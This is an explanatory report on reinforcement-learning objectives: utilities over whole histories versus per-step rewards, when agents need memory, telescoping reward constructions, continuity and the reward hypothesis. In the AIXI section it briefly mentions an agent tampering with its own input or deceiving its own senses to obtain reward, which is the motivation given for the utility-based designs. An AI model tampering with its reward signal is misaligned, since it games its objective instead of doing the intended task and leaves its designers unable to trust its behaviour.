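# Utilities over whole histories and per-step rewards in reinforcement learning, and the memory they require

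## Histories, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that score well by acting and observing what follows. The agent usually receives a number, called a reward, after every action and tries to make the sum of its rewards large. In the standard theory, each reward depends only on the agent's latest action and the situation in which it acted. Many goals also depend on what happened earlier. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) describes a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether a pill at noon is good depends on whether the patient took one at nine. A designer can express such a goal by assigning a value to the whole course of events, but the agent may then have to remember what has already happened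 to act well.

### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward, and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. Jamieson uses a shop's inventory as one example in a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning. The state is the stock level, the action is how much to order, and the reward is sales revenue minus the cost of ordering. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so it makes no difference how a shop with twelve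 boxes in stock came to have them.

A history is the sequence $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ of states and actions in one run, and a prefix is the part that has already happened. A policy gives the probability of each action for every prefix, so the agent can use everything it has seen. A memoryless policy uses only the current state.

The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite on an endless run: if no reward exceeds 1, no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. The standard objective is the expected return of a policy $\pi$,

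$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the histories that the policy and the environment produce together. A history utility $U$ replaces the sum with any function that gives one number to each complete history, and the objective becomes

$$J_U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[U(h)\big].$$

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including this one. They warn that arbitrary functions of this kind are generally intractable to optimise.

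### Three kinds of objective

Between the Markov reward and the history utility lies a third object, which people easily mistake for one or the other.

| Objective | What it depends on | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The current state, the action and the next state | A number at every step |
| History-dependent reward | Everything that has happened so far | A number at every step |
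| History utility | The complete history | One number for the whole run |

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) give the example of an agent that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. This reward depends on the history when the state records only current requests and deliveries. An MDP with such a reward is called a non-Markovian reward decision process. Gaon and Brafman point out that an agent that learns as though the reward were Markov may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort it takes to make. The same reward is Markov if the state also includes a variable that records an outstanding order, so whether a reward is Markov depends on how the state is described.

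A history-dependent reward and a history utility differ in timing. In Armstrong's LessWrong post *utility versus reward function partial equivalence*, the agent receives a reward after each observation but never receives utility, and can only make valuable outcomes more or less likely. The return is a function of the complete history, so every objective built from discounted, bounded rewards is also a history utility. Expressing a history utility as a sum of rewards is harder. For Markov rewards, this problem bears on the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising a sum of scalar rewards can capture everything we mean by a goal.

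### Why a Markov reward needs no memory

If the reward is Markov, there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent observes the state fully, then some memoryless policy does as well as any other policy, including those that use the entire past. Jamieson calls this result surprising in a lecture. It can fail when utility is defined over whole histories.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ over all policies, with or without memory. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

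$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

The proof starts from the moment the agent arrives in $s'$. No later choice can change the rewards it has already collected, and the odds and sizes of the rewards still to come depend only on $s'$ and later actions. The most that any policy can still earn from there is therefore $V^*(s')$, discounted by one step, so the right-hand side of the equation is an upper bound on what any policy can earn from $s$. A policy that picks an action attaining the maximum in each state reaches this bound. Applying the equation at each successive state shows that the policy falls short by at most a remainder that shrinks like $\gamma^n$ after $n$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the remainder is below 0.0003 after 100 steps, and in the limit it is zero. The policy is therefore optimal, even though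 it chooses each action using only the current state.

If its policy depends only on the current state, a shop with 50 stock levels and 10 possible orders needs a table of 500 entries, one for each state and action. A policy that depended on the whole prefix would have to distinguish up to six billion prefixes after only three days. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that optimal policies can also use the past. For instance, an agent may alternate between two equally good actions without gaining or losing anything.

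If the run has a fixed length, the agent also needs to know which step it is on, because ordering stock on the last day is a waste. Adding the step number to the state provides this information but multiplies the size of the table by the number of steps.

A different argument for the same result makes its limits easier to see. Lecture notes from UCSB, the University of California, Santa Barbara, write the value of a policy as

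$$\sum_{s,a} \nu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nu^\pi(s,a)$, the occupancy measure, is the discounted expected number of times the policy takes that action there. For any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure: in each state, pick actions in the proportions in which the original policy picked them. The two therefore have the same value. A Markov reward, in other words, scores a policy by how often and how early each action occurs in each state. Which actions occur together in the same history makes no difference to the score.

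### Apples and pears

That is enough to cause failure on even a very simple goal that depends on earlier choices. Suppose an environment has one state, and the agent picks a fruit twice, an apple or a pear each time, before the run ends. The utility is 1 if the agent picks one of each, in either order, and 0 otherwise.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be any rewards for the first and second pick. They may differ from each other, and $r_2$ may already include the discount. Whatever their values,

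$$[r_1(A)+r_2(P)] + [r_1(P)+r_2(A)] = [r_1(A)+r_2(A)] + [r_1(P)+r_2(P)].$$

A correct ranking needs both brackets on the left to exceed both on the right, which would make the left side larger than the right. So no per-step rewards rank the four histories correctly. Comparing how often agents pick each fruit shows the same limitation. An agent that produces apple–pear half the time and pear–apple the other half picks an apple with probability one half at each step, as does an agent that produces apple–apple half the time and pear–pear the other half. Every Markov reward therefore gives these two agents the same expected return, although one always succeeds and the other always fails.

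Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the closest published example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their environment has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Abel and colleagues also prove that some orderings of histories are ones no Markov reward can reproduce.

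A reward that misranks histories can still produce the right behaviour. Suppose the reward is 1 for an apple on the first pick, 1 for a pear on the second, and 0 otherwise. Apple–pear then gets a total reward of 2 and pear–apple gets 0, even though they have equal utility. But an agent that controls both picks will choose apple–pear and get full utility. It needs to know only the step number, not what it picked before, because a fixed schedule is enough when nothing unexpected can happen. With neither memory nor the step number, it has to pick an apple with the same probability $p$ both times, so it succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half.

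So let a fair coin make the first pick, in full view of the agent, and leave it only the second. An agent without memory picks an apple with some probability $q$, whatever the coin did. If the coin gave an apple the agent succeeds with probability $1-q$, and if it gave a pear, with probability $q$. Its overall chance is

$$\tfrac12(1-q) + \tfrac12 q = \tfrac12$$

for every $q$. The step number is no help now. One bit of memory, recording which fruit came first, lets the agent pick the other one and succeed every time. If that bit becomes part of the state, a reward of 1 for picking the missing fruit is Markov, and the Bellman equation applies again to the enlarged process.

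In a sense the state was badly chosen, because it left out the contents of the basket. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) makes the general point that memory can always go into the state. But the single state already described the environment's dynamics completely, since nothing about what happened next depended on the first fruit. Only the goal makes the basket relevant, so the modeller has to consult the goal before choosing the states.

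*It's a matter of timescale* also distinguishes two operations that are easy to confuse when the designer keeps several scores at once: applying a utility function to each step's rewards and then adding up the results, and adding up the rewards first and then applying the function to the totals. In the fruit task, suppose apples and pears are counted separately and the utility is the smaller of the two counts. The utility of the final basket is then 1 for a mixed pair and 0 for a matched pair, as intended. But a single pick never contains both fruits, so applying the utility to each pick and adding up the results gives 0 for every basket.

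### Memory for the goal and memory for the environment

Most discussion of memory in reinforcement learning concerns a different problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observations may leave the state uncertain. The best action then depends on the whole history. Equivalently, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, the best action depends on the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites this 1994 result as the reason for keeping track of the past.

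Both needs can occur in one task. In an example from *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent moves through a building and observes only which area it is in. Going up from the corridor takes the agent into a room if it has picked up the key, and otherwise leaves it where it was. Sitting on the sofa earns a reward only if the agent has been to the toilet first. The key changes what the agent's next action will do, and the agent would not need to remember picking it up if it could see whether it was holding it. The toilet visit affects the reward the designer chose to give, and the agent would have to remember it even with a perfect view of the building's current state.

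In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) quantify the distinction with two numbers. The reward memory length is the number of recent steps needed to predict the current reward as well as the full history would. The transition memory length is the same quantity for the next observation. They prove that some optimal policy needs to look back no further than the larger of the two. For an MDP with a Markov reward, both numbers are at most 1, which gives the memoryless result again. In the fruit task, with the utility given as reward at the second pick, the transition memory length is still at most 1 but the reward memory length is 2, so the need for memory comes entirely from the goal.

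This is only an upper bound, and it can be very loose. If an ordinary Markov reward arrives $k$ steps late, the reward depends on the past, but the best policy is still the same memoryless one, because the delay doesn't change which actions earn the reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, tested this on a task where the agent must say which of eight intervals the current number falls in. As the delay grew, learning got worse, and neural networks with memory did no better than a plain network without it. An agent with a history-dependent reward therefore needs memory only if the past changes which action is best now, as it does in the example of the coin and the fruit.

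Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, makes a similar distinction in economics. For a decision maker whose tastes depend on past consumption, the relevant state may be the entire history even when the physical state is Markov. Under extra conditions, Haskell splits what the decision maker must remember into a "belief" part, for prediction and attitudes to risk, and a "taste" part, for current utility and patience. This split is not always possible, because in some preference models the same memory serves both purposes. The problem does not arise in a fully observed process with known probabilities and an expected-utility objective, where the state already contains everything needed for prediction and any further memory an optimal policy needs is due to the goal.

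## Rewriting a history utility as a sum of rewards

Rewards that depend only on the current pick can't express the utility in the fruit task, but a reward of 1 for picking the missing fruit second can. The same method works for any utility on a run of fixed length, because the designer can set every reward to zero until the last step and then give the whole utility as the final reward. Such a reward provides no information about which of a learning agent's early choices mattered. The same total can also be spread over the run.

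### The telescoping construction

Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps. Let $h_t$ be the prefix after $t$ steps, so that $h_T$ is the complete history, and choose any policy $\rho$ as a reference. Define the forecast

$$W(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[U(h_T) \mid h_t\big],$$

which is the expected utility if the agent has reached $h_t$ and follows $\rho$ from then on. The reward at step $t$ is the change in the forecast, $R_t = W(h_t) - W(h_{t-1})$. In the sum of these rewards, every forecast except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

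$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = W(h_T) - W(h_0) = U(h_T) - W(h_0).$$

The sum telescopes, leaving the last forecast minus the first. The last forecast equals the utility because the run is over. The first depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. Expected total reward therefore differs from expected utility by the same constant for every policy, so both objectives rank policies the same way.

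The reference policy need not be any good. In the fruit task, let it be "always pick an apple", which on its own always fails. The forecast is 0 at the start, 0 after an apple and 1 after a pear, since the reference policy would follow the pear with an apple. The rewards are then:

| Picks | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple, pear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
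| Pear, apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pear, pear | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Picking a pear first gives a reward equal to the full utility, and picking a second pear gives a negative reward that cancels it. If the reference policy instead picks each fruit with equal probability, the forecast stays at one half whichever fruit is picked first. The first reward is then always 0, and the second is one half for a mixed pair and minus one half for a matched pair. With either reference policy, the reward for picking a pear second depends on which fruit was picked first.

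On a finite horizon, rewards that may depend on the whole history so far can express a preference between probability distributions over histories if and only if the preference satisfies the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*). One preference that violates the axioms ranks every policy with any chance of some disaster below every policy with none, whatever else the policies achieve. No finite utility for the disaster reproduces this ranking, because some fixed gain always outweighs a small enough chance of the disaster.

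### What the reference policy changes

The telescoping rewards are a case of potential-based shaping, an older technique for giving a learning agent extra guidance. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, and adds $\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ to each reward. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on training controllers for language-model agents, proves that, in finite runs, this lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount if the potential is zero at the end. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows potentials that depend on the whole history and requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the return, if the return is discounted. Giving the whole utility as reward at the last step and using the forecast $W$ as the potential until then produces the telescoping rewards.

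Breaking the condition at the end can change what the agent chooses. Suppose a designer of the fruit task leaves a potential of 2 on every basket whose second fruit is an apple. If the first fruit was an apple, a second apple now brings a total of 2 and a pear only 1, so the agent chooses the matched pair.

Any reference policy gives the same ranking of policies, but the agent may learn faster with one than with another. Designers also often have to estimate the forecast. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced a method that trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return from every prefix and uses the differences between successive predictions as rewards. Errors in the intermediate predictions cancel when the rewards are summed, but an error in the last prediction remains, so the agent may end up maximising a slightly different objective. *RUDDER* also warns that the redistributed rewards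 may contain spurious signals. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tested the method on a watch-repair task in which a single decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, it took an average of 3,327 episodes to converge, compared with 1,532 for a rival method that uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control and credits only the decisions that changed them.

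*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. The prefix is the solution so far, and the reward for a step is the change in the probability that a separate reference policy, the "prover", would reach the correct answer from there. If the prover nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, this probability barely changes and the rewards are close to zero. With a well-chosen prover, which could be weaker than the model in training, adding these rewards to the one for the final answer made learning five to six times as sample-efficient. The gain depends on crediting each step only with its own change. If the update also counted the changes at later steps, they would telescope to the final outcome, and the choice of prover would make no difference to the expected update.

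### Endless runs

In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong proves four theorems about when an agent that maximises rewards and an agent that maximises utility choose the same policies. The rewards may depend on the whole prefix. The utilities apply to whole worlds, which can include facts the agent never observes. But a policy can respond only to observations, so the comparison depends only on the expected utility given the observed history.

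Two of the theorems concern finite runs. Adding up the rewards gives an equivalent utility, and the telescoping construction gives equivalent rewards for any utility. The third theorem concerns endless runs, where the discounted sum of bounded rewards is an equivalent, bounded utility. The fourth converts utilities back to discounted rewards, and it needs an extra condition.

If the $m$-th reward has weight $\gamma^m$ in the return, the construction has to undo the discount:

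$$R_m = \gamma^{-m}\big[W(h_m) - W(h_{m-1})\big].$$

After $n$ steps the discounted rewards add up to $W(h_n) - W(h_0)$, as before, but an endless run has no last step at which the forecast must equal the utility. Armstrong therefore requires that the utility "asymptotically ignores the future". That is, for some function $f(m)$ that shrinks to zero, the choice between any two policies after any prefix of length $m$ changes expected utility by less than $f(m)$.

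To see why that is enough, suppose the agent follows a policy $\pi$. The expected value of $W(h_n)$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ for $n$ steps and then switching to the reference policy. Staying with $\pi$ instead would change the expected utility by less than $f(n)$. The expected total reward from the first $n$ steps is therefore within $f(n)$ of $J_U(\pi) - W(h_0)$, and the difference goes to zero as $n$ grows.

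### Rewards that grow without bound

The factor $\gamma^{-m}$ can make the rewards grow without bound even when the utility is bounded. In another of Armstrong's examples, the agent chooses $a$ or $b$ at every step, and choosing $a$ at step $m$ adds $\beta^m$ to the utility, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With "always $b$" as the reference policy, the reward for choosing $a$ at step $m$ is $(\beta/\gamma)^m$, which grows exponentially with $m$ if $\beta$ is larger than $\gamma$. (The post has the inequality the wrong way round.) For $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the utility never exceeds 19, but the reward for choosing $a$ at step 100 is about 223.

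A larger discount factor solves the problem here, but no discount factor below 1 would solve it if choosing $a$ at step $m$ added $1/m^2$ to the utility instead. The utility would still have a finite maximum, about 1.64, but the rewards $\gamma^{-m}/m^2$ would eventually grow without bound for any $\gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward would be about 4 at step 100 and about 35,000 at step 200.

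A third utility fails the condition altogether. It is 1 if the agent never chooses $b$ and 0 if it ever does. After any number of $a$'s, the utility still depends on the agent's future choices, because choosing $a$ forever gives 1 and choosing $b$ next gives 0. If the reference policy is "always $b$", the forecast is 0 after every prefix. All the rewards are therefore 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer $a$, although choosing it forever would give utility 1. Armstrong points out that the same happens with any reference policy that is certain to choose $b$ eventually.

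That leaves reference policies that might never choose $b$. Take "always $a$". The forecast is 1 until the first $b$ and 0 from then on, so every reward is 0 except the one for the first $b$. If that comes at step $m$, the reward is

$$\gamma^{-m}(0 - 1) = -\gamma^{-m}.$$

After discounting, the penalty is 1 at any step, so adding the starting forecast of 1 gives the right utility on every history. Rewards can therefore express this utility, and the example shows only that a bad choice of reference policy fails. Before discounting, however, the penalty must grow with time, because a late $b$ must lower the utility as much as an early one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for a first $b$ is about 2.9 at step 10 and about 38,000 at step 100.

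### Continuous utilities

No construction can keep the penalties bounded, and the reason is a property called continuity. A history utility is continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two histories with the same first $H$ steps have utilities within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) use this definition in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* to prove that an agent can learn near-optimal policies for such utilities from a finite number of samples.

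Every discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, even if the rewards depend on the whole past. Let $D$ be the difference between the largest and the smallest possible reward. Two histories with the same first $H$ steps have the same first $H$ rewards, and each later pair of rewards differs by at most $D$, so their returns differ by at most

$$D\,(\gamma^{H} + \gamma^{H+1} + \cdots) = \frac{D\,\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

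This shrinks to zero as $H$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 66 steps determine the return to within 0.01. "Never $b$" is not continuous, because a $b$ can still follow any finite number of $a$'s, so no bounded rewards can reproduce it.

The bound also explains why discounted bounded rewards cannot express the $1/m^2$ utility. That utility is continuous, but two histories that agree for $m$ steps can still differ in utility by roughly $1/m$, and such rewards allow only a difference that shrinks like $\gamma^m$. Conversely, if the largest possible difference shrinks like $\gamma^m$, successive forecasts can differ by no more than that, and the telescoping rewards stay bounded. The $1/m^2$ utility needs a slower discount. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents that may use any weights with a finite sum. If the reward at step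 $m$ has weight $1/m^2$, a reward of 1 for each $a$ is enough. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that such an agent sticks to its plans if the weights belong to fixed dates. If the weights instead depend on how far in the future a reward is, only geometric discounting guarantees this. An agent with fixed-date weights may therefore need to know which step it is on.

Continuity is a little stricter than Armstrong's condition. Suppose an agent has no influence on an endless series of fair coin flips, and the utility is 1 if the series contains infinitely many heads and 0 otherwise. This utility is not continuous, because no finite prefix of the series determines its value. But it meets Armstrong's condition, because it doesn't depend on the agent's future choices.

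The goal "$p$ happens infinitely often", where $p$ might be that a robot returns to its charging station, also can't be written as a sum of rewards. After any prefix, the utility can still be 1, if $p$ happens at every later step, or 0, if $p$ never happens again. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties of whole histories, can easily express this goal. Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL and reward machines, which are finite-state machines that emit rewards, can each express a task that the other cannot.

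Unlike "never $b$", this goal can't be expressed as a sum of rewards even if the rewards can be of unlimited size. Suppose some rewards had a discounted sum of 1 on every history with infinitely many $p$'s and 0 on every other history. We can construct a history that starts without $p$. If $p$ never occurred, the running total would approach 0, so it must eventually fall below one third. Once it does, we let $p$ occur at every step. If this continued forever, the total would approach 1, so it must eventually rise above two thirds. We then withhold $p$ until the total is below one third again, and repeat. The resulting history contains infinitely many $p$'s, but its running total never converges, which contradicts the assumption that its rewards sum to 1.

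### Utilities for a universal agent

Continuity also determines how far one can generalise AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected sum of rewards. No computer can run it exactly. In a 2012 LessWrong post, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen proposed a version that maximises a utility function, partly out of concern that the original would tamper with its own input to obtain reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a rigorous general version in which any continuous utility over histories can replace the sum of rewards.

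They require continuity because without it there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent can take a certain action once, for an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9, and at step 100 it gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever gives nothing, so the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes without reaching it. If the reward were discounted at $\gamma = 0.9$, the best time to act would be step 4.

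Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gets nothing in a similar environment for a different reason. It counts only the rewards of the next two steps, so at each step it plans to collect at the next one, and it never collects. The agent always has a best policy by its own criterion, but which policy is best changes from step to step.

If the utility is continuous and there are finitely many actions and observations, a best policy exists. There is a sequence of deterministic policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. Infinitely many of them agree on the first action, because there are finitely many possibilities. Among these, infinitely many also agree on what to do at the second step, whatever the agent has observed, and so on. The choices they agree on define a limit policy. For any $H$, the sequence contains policies that match the limit policy for the first $H$ steps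 and have expected utilities arbitrarily close to the supremum. By continuity, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a large enough $H$ puts their expected utilities within $\varepsilon$ of the limit policy's, so the limit policy attains the supremum.

In the waiting example, the policies "act at step $n$" converge to "never act" as $n$ grows, and the utility drops from nearly 1 to 0 in the limit. The argument only requires that no such drop occurs, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary. The utility "never $b$" is discontinuous, but it jumps up in the limit, which is harmless. Policies that postpone the first $b$ longer and longer all get utility 0, and their limit, "always $a$", gets 1 and is optimal.

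With finitely many actions and observations, a continuous utility is also bounded, which keeps expected utility finite. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) considers an agent that gives every computable environment positive probability. If its utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, because there are environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

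A history utility for such an agent must also assign values to histories that end, because some of AIXI's hypotheses make no predictions beyond a certain point. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of one half, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. If the end of the history means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth two thirds. But the end could also mean only that the hypothesis makes no predictions about what follows. An agent that then assumes the worst still expects a reward of 1 at every step from that point on, because no smaller reward exists. Under this interpretation, the risky policy is worth four thirds, which makes it the better choice.

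*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) calls its function a utility over histories, but in this report's terms the function is a history-dependent reward. It gives every prefix a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers. That sum is the history utility, and it is continuous. Hibbard wanted the agent to compute the numbers from a learned model of its environment, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving its own senses.

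On a finite run, any history utility can be written as a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on the whole prefix of the history up to that step. The fruit task is ruled out only when each reward must depend on just the current state and action. Yang and colleagues turn a history-dependent objective into an ordinary one by making the whole prefix the state, but the number of prefixes grows exponentially with the length of the run. Most goals need far less memory. The penalty for a first $b$, for instance, depends only on the step number and on whether a $b$ has already occurred.

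## When rewards that read only the current state are enough

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives at each step. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and on what the number may depend on. If a goal is a single memoryless policy that the designer wants the agent to follow, the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 whenever it doesn't. The hypothesis is almost as easy to satisfy if rewards may depend on the whole past, because the telescoping construction then applies. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*,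 note that computing such rewards generally requires a complete memory of the history. It is harder to determine which goals a Markov reward can express.

### Preferences between gambles

To work out when rewards that read only the current state are enough, theorists start from preferences instead of numbers. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences.

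The preferences here compare lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such preferences. Completeness requires that of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity rules out cycles. Together, these two axioms put all lotteries in a single order from worst to best.

Continuity lets a designer measure the gaps between histories. If $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ at least as good as $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ must be exactly as good as $B$. The designer can then give the best history a utility of 1, the worst a utility of 0, and any other history a utility of $p$, where a gamble with probability $p$ of the best history and $1-p$ of the worst is exactly as good as that history. The preference for avoiding a disaster no matter what else is lost violates this axiom,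 because any gamble that might lead to the disaster is worse than any history that avoids it.

Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides whether the third lottery applies, but has not shown the result. If the third lottery applies, the choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, the original preference should decide. Independence makes the utility of a lottery the average of the utilities of its histories.

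Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Applied to histories, the theorem gives the objective $J_U$, but it treats every history as a separate outcome and assumes nothing about the steps that make it up. The best action may therefore depend on the entire history so far.

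### What memorylessness allows and forbids

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a fifth axiom. Let $\tau$ be a prefix that ends in state $s$, let $L$ and $M$ be two lotteries over continuations from $s$, and write $\tau \cdot L$ for "first $\tau$, then $L$". The preferences are memoryless if, for every such choice,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". They prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if every transition $t$ has a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ such that

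$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$$

for every continuation $\tau$. The designer now has to specify two numbers for each transition instead of one for each history. The proof is short. By memorylessness, putting $t$ in front of every continuation leaves their ranking the same, including the ranking of lotteries. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. The change of zero is $r(t)$ and the change of unit is $m(t)$.

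The multiplier distinguishes this from an ordinary reward. Suppose a player wins 1 or 0 in a round of a game and can double the stakes beforehand. Doubling has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2. A player who forgets whether the stakes were doubled can still play optimally, because doubling doesn't change which outcomes or gambles are better. In general, after a prefix $\tau$, the utility of the whole history is $u(\tau)$ plus a positive number times the utility of the continuation, so the continuation that was best without the prefix is still best. If the utilities of endless runs converge, some memoryless policy is therefore optimal.

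Under the axiom, the agent can care about the past, but the past can't change which of two continuations is better. The fruit task violates this because after an apple, a pear is better than another apple, so memorylessness requires a pear to be better than an apple on its own. After a pear, the apple is better, which requires the opposite. The care robot's task violates it too, since a pill at noon is better than no pill only if the patient didn't take one at nine. An agent that adds two returns with different discount rates also violates it, because the relative weight of the two returns changes with each step.

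A negative multiplier would fit the fruit task exactly. If the apple has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and the pear has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of −1, then apple–pear has utility $0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$, pear–apple has $1 - 0 = 1$, and the matched pairs have $0 + 0 = 0$ and $1 - 1 = 0$. But a negative multiplier reverses the ranking of everything that follows, so the agent has to remember the multiplier's sign, which is the one bit of memory the task needs.

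### From a multiplier to a plain sum

To get rid of the multiplier, the size of later stakes must not depend on the past either. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the condition additivity. In one version, which they trace to a 1976 text on preferences over time, it applies to any prefixes $\tau_1, \tau_2$ that end in the same state and any continuations $\tau_3, \tau_4$ that start there:

$$\tfrac12\,\tau_1\tau_3 + \tfrac12\,\tau_2\tau_4 \;\sim\; \tfrac12\,\tau_1\tau_4 + \tfrac12\,\tau_2\tau_3.$$

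The sign $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". Both gambles contain the same prefixes and continuations with the same probabilities, and differ only in how these are paired. Together with memorylessness, indifference between the gambles makes every multiplier equal to 1 and the utility a plain sum of Markov rewards. The doubling game violates this condition because an even chance of "double and win" or "don't double and lose" is worth 1, while an even chance of "double and lose" or "don't double and win" is worth one half. The fruit task also violates it, since one gamble corresponds to an agent that always produces a mixed pair, worth 1, and the other to an agent that always produces a matched pair, worth 0.

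Ordinary discounting is the case in which every multiplier equals $\gamma$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead treat discounting as a chance that the run ends. For example, $\gamma = 0.9$ means that an undiscounted agent's run has an extra 10% chance of ending after every step.

A still stricter condition, path-obliviousness, requires that only the first and last states affect utility. Utility is then the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first, as with the shaping rewards that cancel over a run. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

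| Added condition | Utility of step $t$ followed by $\tau$ | What the past can change about later choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Anything, including which continuation is better |
| Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$, with $m(t) > 0$ | How much is at stake |
| Additivity | $r(t) + u(\tau)$ | Nothing |
| Path-obliviousness | Potential at the end minus potential at the start | Nothing, and the route has no value of its own |

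### Discounts that depend on the state

Multipliers make a real difference. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if the agent does it immediately and 70 if it takes one more step first. From the high path, going down both levels at once is worth 70, and waiting a step first is worth 60.

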